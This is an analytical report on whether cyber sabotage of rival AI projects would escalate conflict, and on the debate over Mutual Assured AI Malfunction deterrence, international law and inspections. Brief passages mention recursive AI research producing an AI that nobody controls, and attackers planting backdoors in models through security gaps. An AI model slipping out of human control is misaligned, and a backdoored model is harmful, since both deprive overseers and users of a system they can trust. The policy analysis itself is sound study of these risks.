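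*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies using incident data, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or war. The usual explanation is that most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a conflict worse. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, wrote in a discussion published by the Atlantic Council that most experts used to think cyber operations were dangerously likely to escalate conflicts, and that this kind of research has only recently begun to change their minds.

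Incident data omit attacks that nobody has disclosed, and may omit secret retaliation for the attacks they include. States also choose their attacks carefully. If they avoid the ones most likely to start a war, the record will make cyberattacks as a whole look safer than they are.

Even without these problems, 250 cases would be too few to rule out a small risk of war. If none of them had led to war, the true risk could still be as high as 1.2 per cent per attack, the upper limit that statisticians get by dividing 3 by the number of cases. At that rate, a campaign of 50 attacks would have about a 45 per cent chance of starting at least one war (1 − 0.988⁵⁰). The real risk may be far lower.

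*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) argues from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer an "escalatory offramp", meaning that a leader under pressure to respond to a rival can order a cyberattack instead of an air strike. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* is more cautious, because nobody has yet seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

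Both views may be right in different circumstances. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations relieve pressure when relations are fairly calm, because they give leaders a non-lethal option that threatens the other side less than conventional weapons do. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities can make war more likely. Most of the evidence comes from calmer periods, but an AI race might be most dangerous when one side seems about to win.

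### What players do in simulated AI races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two other actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their choices secret, and each has scores for cyber, military and diplomatic power. A facilitator decides what happens.

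*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 simulation games from September 2020 to July 2024. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams also bribed employees and attacked each other's secret projects. In one game, the American government and Microsoft launched a joint cyber operation against a secret project at the Chinese company Tencent. Most teams deceived the others, for instance by signing a treaty to restrict research and then continuing it in secret.

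In the games, these contests often did not stay limited. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Sometimes governments hurriedly negotiated an agreement near the end, and one side then broke it, setting off a cyber or military conflict in the last few minutes. Running the games made the facilitators considerably more worried about a direct war over AI.

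The games are more useful for suggesting what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the study. They had completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. Giving each team a cyber power score also encourages players to use that power.

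Players also face no real consequences if they start a war. They know roughly when the game will end, so they have little reason to fear retaliation afterwards. Real governments normally expect to keep dealing with each other, but one that believed a rival's next model would settle the contest for good might behave more like a player on the last turn.

### Why an AI contest could escalate differently

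The victims of most past cyberattacks could expect to recover. The Ukrainian electricity distributors, for example, restored power within hours. But a government in an AI race might fear that it would never catch up. Mueller notes that leaders weigh the risks of attacking against the future they expect if they do nothing. Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Such a belief could lead them to attack even if it were mistaken.

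Threatening retaliation in kind may be a weak deterrent against a state that is behind in AI, because that state may gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to ruin the leader's. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The leader would then have to threaten something else, such as economic or military punishment, which could widen the conflict.

Spying could also provoke an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* warns that a state may mistake a rival's intelligence gathering for preparations for a cyberattack, and then attack first. Researchers have studied this danger mainly for nuclear weapons. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* adds that malware might spread accidentally from an ordinary military network to one connected with nuclear forces. An AI company that found an intruder in its training system would have similar trouble telling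 spying from sabotage, because the access needed to copy a model's weights may also be enough to alter them.

A suspected attack may not have been an attack. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an employee's mistake at a Florida water plant that the media reported as a major cyberattack. AI developers have far more faults to explain than a water plant does. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 faults in a training system come from sabotage. If investigators recognise nine of them but wrongly suspect sabotage in 1 per cent of the innocent cases, they will have about 109 suspicious faults, about 100 of them false alarms. A government that retaliated for each one would be wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreed communication channels could give the accused side a chance to explain.

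Sabotage of a commercial AI system could also escalate if the military uses the same system. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the work by Kreps and colleagues, describe civilian and military uses of AI as virtually indistinguishable and deeply integrated. A saboteur who wants only to slow a company's next product might therefore disable a model that the army uses for planning, and the victim could mistake the attack for the start of a war. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI could run on distinct hardware or follow special safety rules to distinguish it from civilian AI. That might help an attacker avoid military systems, but it would also make those systems easier to find.

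Fast, automated responses would leave less time to notice such mistakes. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied related pressures in a war game with 580 players, in which some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system or knew that their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. But vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate their nuclear response or let lower-ranking officers order it. Overconfidence in their own hacking made other teams more aggressive. The same pressures could affect governments that rely on AI for cyber defence, although these players faced no real consequences either.

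There are also reasons to expect restraint. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders decide whether to fight. This argument is weaker if governments let software retaliate on its own, though he thinks AI is unlikely to start wars independently in the near future. Fearon suggests that the fear of hidden intrusions could even discourage war slightly, since no government could be sure that its own weapons would work, but his argument requires both sides to be about equally unsure.

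Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), an interview about cyber and nuclear risks, warns against relying on analogies such as Pearl Harbor when data are scarce, because such comparisons draw attention to the worst or least likely outcomes. The same caution applies to AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states hold back AI by threatening sabotage, but they say that whether sabotage would lead to escalation still needs research.

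### What international law forbids

International law has no rule specifically about sabotaging AI models. Governments agree that existing law applies to cyber operations, but they disagree about what it forbids. The table shows how three general rules apply to an operation that secretly makes a model worse without damaging equipment.

| Rule | What it forbids | Would secretly degrading a model break it? |
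|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | Attacks comparable in scale and effects to armed force | Probably not, if nobody is hurt and nothing breaks |
| Non-intervention | Coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself | Unclear |
| Sovereignty | Interfering with systems on another state's territory, if this is a binding rule | Governments disagree |

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. A cyberattack that blew up a data centre's power supply could count as force. A state would struggle to justify such an attack merely because it feared what a rival's AI might do one day. Mueller notes that striking first may be legal if the enemy is about to attack, but a preventive war usually is not.

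The rule of non-intervention protects a state's freedom to choose its own economic, political and foreign policies. A breach requires coercion, and it is hard to say whether a government has been coerced if it does not know that anyone has interfered. The model may also belong to a private company, so damaging it might not affect any decision of the state. The case for a breach would be stronger if the saboteur were trying to force the government to abandon a national AI programme.

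The dispute over sovereignty matters most for hidden sabotage. Britain said in 2018 that it did not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France said in 2019 that merely breaking into French computer systems could violate its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide by legal experts, takes a position between the two. It treats a cyber operation as a violation of sovereignty if the operation causes physical damage, or stops equipment from working so that someone has to repair or replace parts. It records no agreement on operations that only alter data or slow a system down, and degrading a model would probably fall into that group.

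If a state's attack breaks international law, the victim's government may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate, stop short of force and aim to make the attacking state comply with the law. A company has no such right under international law and would probably commit a crime if it hacked back.

Mistaken attribution is a legal risk as well as a political one, because a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state itself breaks the law. It is safer to expel diplomats or impose sanctions that are lawful even if the attribution is wrong.

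The disagreement over sovereignty also affects how far a victim may go. On the French view, secretly degrading a model could be unlawful, and the victim could respond in kind only within the limits on countermeasures. On the British view, the sabotage might be lawful unless it broke another rule, such as non-intervention. If so, the victim could also sabotage the attacker's model without having to prove who started it.

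## Does the threat of sabotage keep rivals from racing?

No government is publicly known to have held back an AI project for fear of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless argue in their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that this fear can restrain every AI power, and they want governments to strengthen it. Critics doubt that a state could recognise a dangerous project in time, stop it for long or avoid a war in the attempt. Delaney estimates about a one in four chance that the theory works in practice.

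### The argument

MAIM depends on four premises:

1. A state expects disaster if a rival builds superintelligence first.
2. It can tell when the rival's project becomes dangerous.
3. It can disable the project before it succeeds.
4. The rival will then back down instead of rebuilding or going to war.

If all four hold, racing is pointless, because the leader would lose its project before it paid off.

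Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the first premise by pointing to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Wildeford and Delaney, in their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It could also produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten even the leader's allies.

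*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more sceptical about what the winner would gain. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find valuable tasks for it and do them more cheaply than by other means. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since CNAS discusses human-level AI, while Hendrycks and Khoja discuss something far stronger.

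Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If China does not expect superintelligence, it has no reason to threaten anyone over it, and an American breakthrough might catch China unprepared.

The third premise looks strongest now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

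### A description or a recommendation?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the theory's proponents write more cautiously that they "expect it will become the default regime". The cautious claim fits the evidence better, because although governments spy on AI companies, neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage the other's attempt at superintelligence.

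Delaney separates "descriptive MAIM", the claim that threats of sabotage will stop one country from building superintelligence alone, from "normative MAIM", the claim that this would be the safest way forward. Someone could accept the first claim and still want to escape the situation it describes.

Hendrycks and colleagues make both claims, and propose several measures to keep the situation stable. States would agree on an escalation ladder and discuss which AI activities they would not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to seek dominance. Later, they could let each other check where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres.

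Whether this is desirable depends on three judgements that Delaney sets out: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one the United States dominates.

Suppose the chance of safe superintelligence is 40 per cent in a race and 70 per cent after a joint slowdown. If a safe future under American dominance is worth 1, a safe shared future 0.8 and everything else 0, then racing is worth 0.4 and the slowdown 0.56. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which uses the threat of sabotage to bring about the slowdown, is better than racing as long as its chance of ending in war is below about 29 per cent (1 − 0.4/0.56). But if the chances of safety are instead 90 and 95 per cent, racing is worth 0.9 and the slowdown 0.76, so MAIM is worse even with no risk of war.

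### Could a rival tell when to attack?

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states will struggle to judge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than American competitors' models. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and at any of a dozen or more companies. A government that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to hide how well it is doing.

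Arnold worries that a state might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough until it is too late to act. The second mistake could do so much harm that states would tolerate many of the first. If a state expects to lose 100 units by ignoring a real threat and 10 by attacking, it does best to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real threat is above 10 per cent. At that threshold, nine in ten attacks would hit a harmless project.

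He also describes how each side's fear could increase the other's. Each suspects that it will be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each is tempted to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They recommend inspections and agreed escalation ladders to reduce the danger. This is a fair defence of those measures, but it does not support the second premise, because a threat to stop a project does not deter anyone who expects to keep the project hidden.

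A related objection is that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a threshold that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that waiting until then leaves a state almost no margin for error. Drawing the line earlier is hard, because a model built to write better software also becomes more useful for AI research. Even its developers cannot predict exactly how capable it will be, and it may improve further after training. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

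Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to intervene. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

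Those comparisons answer only part of the objection. A government notices at once if the power fails or a jet appears on radar, so it can be vague about when it would respond. But it might not notice when a rival's AI systems take over the last few research tasks from people.

Inspections would help a state see whether a rival has crossed the line, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. The MIRI essay calls this circular because the threat depends on that knowledge, which the state would gain only after the threat had worked. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis acknowledges that the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

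### Would the leader stop?

The threat of sabotage may not deter the leader if an attack would delay it by only a few weeks. Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can return to a clean checkpoint. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. He had not seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, halt AI development in a game.

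Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project and hope that the attack fails, because giving up the project would lose it just as surely as a successful attack would. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument in their reply.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose that winning the race is worth S to the leader, stopping voluntarily is worth B, and racing but losing the project is worth F. If q is the chance that sabotage ends the project for good, the leader does best to stop when q is greater than

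(S − B) / (S − F)

In the table, winning is worth 100.

| What happens if the leader stops | Value of stopping (B) | Value of racing and losing the project (F) | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival races on | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The rival stops too | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| The rival stops too and shares the benefits of safer AI | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| The rival stops too, but would have punished a refusal | 50 | −50 | 33% |

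The RAND objection describes the first row, where only the certainty of sabotage would deter the leader. The next two rows show that a threat works much better if the state making it also offers restraint. Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to attack American projects would probably also agree to limit its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects the opposite, because it thinks China gains by slowing others down while speeding up its own work. If American leaders believe that, they will think the first row describes their situation.

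In strategists' terms, the last row adds deterrence by punishment to deterrence by denial. Denial means making the rival's project likely to fail, while punishment means making the rival regret the attempt even if it succeeds, for instance by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Denial is usually more stable, but Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment because sabotage is too weak, and that this would make MAIM much more dangerous.

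Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Gradually escalating attacks would show how seriously others took the matter. The leader would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less risky research methods if those drew fewer attacks. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the original, because the race would continue.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

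The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Under MAD, a country that launched a nuclear attack could expect the victim's surviving weapons to destroy it in return, so neither side needed to hurry to strike first.

Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating afterward as in nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney object that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that the victim might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can work despite both problems because it does not depend on retaliation. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has reason to hesitate, even if it can't tell who would do it.

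But acting first also removes one of MAD's stabilising features. If the first side to attack can cripple the other's project and keep its own, both have a reason to attack early. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression and sabotage is self-defence. Each government could sincerely see its own actions as self-defence, which would make it harder for either to back down.

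Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that precedent is discouraging for deterrence. Years of sabotage, assassinations and finally bombing may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but the threat of such attacks did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, compare several possible futures, including one called "Threat of Sabotage" in which such threats keep the world stable, but they prefer an internationally agreed halt. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to such an agreement, since states would be unlikely to trust a halt unless they could detect and stop cheating.

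### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025, Delaney reduced the theory to three premises and gave each a probability. He assumed that the United States leads in AI and that China threatens sabotage.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
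| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes his 25 per cent estimate as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much longer. By his own definitions, however, it is the chance that this delay happens and the United States also gives way. The first two premises are enough to produce a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42 per cent.

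The result moves in proportion to each factor, so halving any one of them halves it.

| Change to the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| China is certain to fear American superintelligence | 36% |
| China is only 30% likely to act | 13% |
| The United States is certain to back down | 42% |
| All three probabilities rise by 10 points | 39% |
| All three fall by 10 points | 15% |

Even if one premise were certain, the result would still be below half. Someone convinced by CNAS that AGI does not automatically bring dominance might lower the first number. It may be reasonable to raise the second slightly, because Iran attacked Amazon's data centres three months after Delaney wrote. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* makes clear that Iran was responding to an American military operation, which is very different from a peacetime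 attack on a training run.

Delaney's 25 per cent also leaves out the case in which the United States expects Chinese sabotage and so never starts racing. China then has no reason to act, and the second premise is false even though the threat succeeded. Delaney recognises this possibility, but because he does not count it, the true chance of a MAIM-related delay could be higher. His probabilities are personal judgements, and he treats them as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

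### Why a secret weapon makes a poor threat

A secret ability to sabotage a rival cannot deter that rival. In the second row of the earlier table, the leader stops if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 50 per cent. Suppose the real chance is 60 per cent, because the rival has secretly broken into the leader's training system, but the leader believes it is only 10 per cent. The leader goes ahead, even though stopping would have served it better.

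The rival could reveal the break-in to make the threat believable, but the leader would then search its systems, close the gap and perhaps cut the chance of sabotage to 20 per cent, which would make racing worthwhile again. Disclosure weakens cyber operations more than it weakens most weapons. A country can parade a missile without making it less dangerous, but it may lose access to a computer network as soon as the network's owner learns of the break-in. When American agencies exposed the Volt Typhoon hackers, they also told utilities how to find and remove them.

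A state has a reason to keep its best tools hidden until it wants to use them. Both sides may then have powerful means of sabotage but underestimate the other's, which makes each more likely to provoke an attack it would have avoided had it known what its rival could do.

A state can partly get around this problem by demonstrating its skill on one target and leaving the leading rival to guess what else it can reach, or by relying on weaknesses that take years to repair, such as a dependence on scarce electrical transformers. Missiles also remain a credible threat after everyone knows about them. But threats that still work after they are revealed tend to be more visible and violent, which pushes a government that wants to deter openly toward escalation.

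Hendrycks and Khoja say early acts of sabotage can signal to a rival that it has gone too far. But a rival that mistakes the sabotage for a bug receives no signal. The saboteur therefore has to make the attack noticeable, which helps the victim repair the damage and guard against another attack.

### The hardening dilemma

Better security at an AI developer makes both quiet sabotage and spying harder. A rival that can no longer see what the developer is doing may assume the worst, and if it can no longer interfere with the software either, a missile strike may be its only remaining way to stop the project. Better security could therefore make war more likely.

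Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the United States adopting security level 5, the standard intended to resist the most capable states. Weaker security would let rivals see more and give them a less violent way to intervene. He suggests that those who prefer the race should harden data centres early, learn to spread training over many sites and commit the United States to severe retaliation.

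The case for deliberately leaving security gaps has a serious weakness, because a government cannot choose who exploits them. A gap that lets Chinese intelligence check on an American project would also let thieves copy its weights, or let someone plant a backdoor in a model that banks and armies later use. It would be hard to justify asking a company to accept those risks so that a foreign government could sabotage it less destructively.

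There is also strong pressure in the other direction, to keep AI data centres running. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls this a matter of critical national importance. It criticises the government for not designating the data centres as critical infrastructure, which leaves no federal agency responsible for studying new risks to them and working with the industry.

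Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardens its AI project and refuses to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. Hardening alone is a poor signal, because an innocent company also has reason to protect itself from criminals, corrupt employees, Iranian drones and power failures. The kind of protection is a better signal. Locking down the model weights is normal commercial caution, but moving a huge training cluster into a mountain would look like preparation for a war over AI.

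Hardening a large project against sabotage may also provoke an attack. The work takes years, and a rival can see much of the construction. If the rival expects to be unable to stop the project once the work is finished, it has a motive to attack before then.

The table shows how inspections might ease the dilemma.

| Protection | What the rival can see | How it could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security | A great deal, by spying | Quiet sabotage, though criminals could get in too |
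| Strong security, no inspections | Little beyond buildings and power use | Mostly physical attack |
| Strong security with inspections | Whatever the agreement covers | Negotiation first, physical attack as a last resort |

The last option is the most attractive but also the hardest to achieve. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that the usual arms-control method of counting and capping weapons doesn't suit AI, because AI is a general technology rather than a class of weapon. It sees the contest as a competition for inputs such as compute, chip factories and skilled people. Inspectors could count some of those inputs, but the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a military model.

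Some researchers would rather make attacks pointless than keep AI projects vulnerable to them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack and recover, without restricting the pace of American progress. They draw on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

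Resilience reassures the country that has it, but it does less to reassure a rival that expects to be dominated by that country's AI. The rival would also lose its chance to stop the project. The restraint and assurances that Mazarr proposes are meant to address that fear, but they bring back the commitment problem.

The MIRI essay suggests moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see than the abilities of an unfinished model, and states would have more time to react. But the world would also have to give up or delay many useful AI systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues develop this idea into a treaty that would stop dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. States that fear losing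 a race would first have to agree to it, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them.

### Preparing for extreme measures

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote the CNAS report, which came out in late August 2026 and drew criticism in September. He recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

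TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the most dangerous one. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting a Chinese AGI project.

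TechRadar's headline goes further, since preparing for a decision is different from recommending an attack. The article also claims that the report treats AGI as inevitable, although CNAS says it makes no judgement about whether AGI will arrive. But TechRadar raises good questions about how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge too gradually for anyone to observe when it arrives.

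*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of such attacks "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warns that the ideas could become official policy because people move between CNAS and the US government. One editorial does not show what Chinese leaders think, but it does show how preparations meant to clarify a threat can look like plans for aggression. Delaney says supporters of MAIM might want contingency plans for war, so that leaders have better options in a crisis. Those plans would be safer if the other side understood what would trigger them, but the published summary of the CNAS report does not specify the triggers.

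Other Americans want to deter Chinese attacks instead. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, accuses China of a coordinated campaign that includes distillation, theft and sabotage. It says the US government must "go on offense" to counter and deter the campaign, and proposes steps for Congress. There is much better evidence of copying than of sabotage.

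A policy like Mahmood's conflicts with MAIM because it aims to make China afraid to sabotage American AI, and MAIM works only if the United States believes that China would do it. The more successfully Washington deters sabotage, the less reason it has to slow down. The United States could try to combine the two approaches by promising retaliation for attacks on ordinary AI development and accepting limits on automated AI research, but Chinese officials would have to be able to tell ordinary development from automated research.

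CNAS reports that the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

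An incident channel could be useful even if the two sides never agree on a red line. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing retaliated. If a Chinese training run failed suspiciously, Beijing could ask about it before blaming the United States. A government that had ordered the sabotage would probably deny it, so the channel would help most in clearing up accidents. Either side could also use it to warn about a project it considered too dangerous, but the channel wouldn't let them verify each other's answers.
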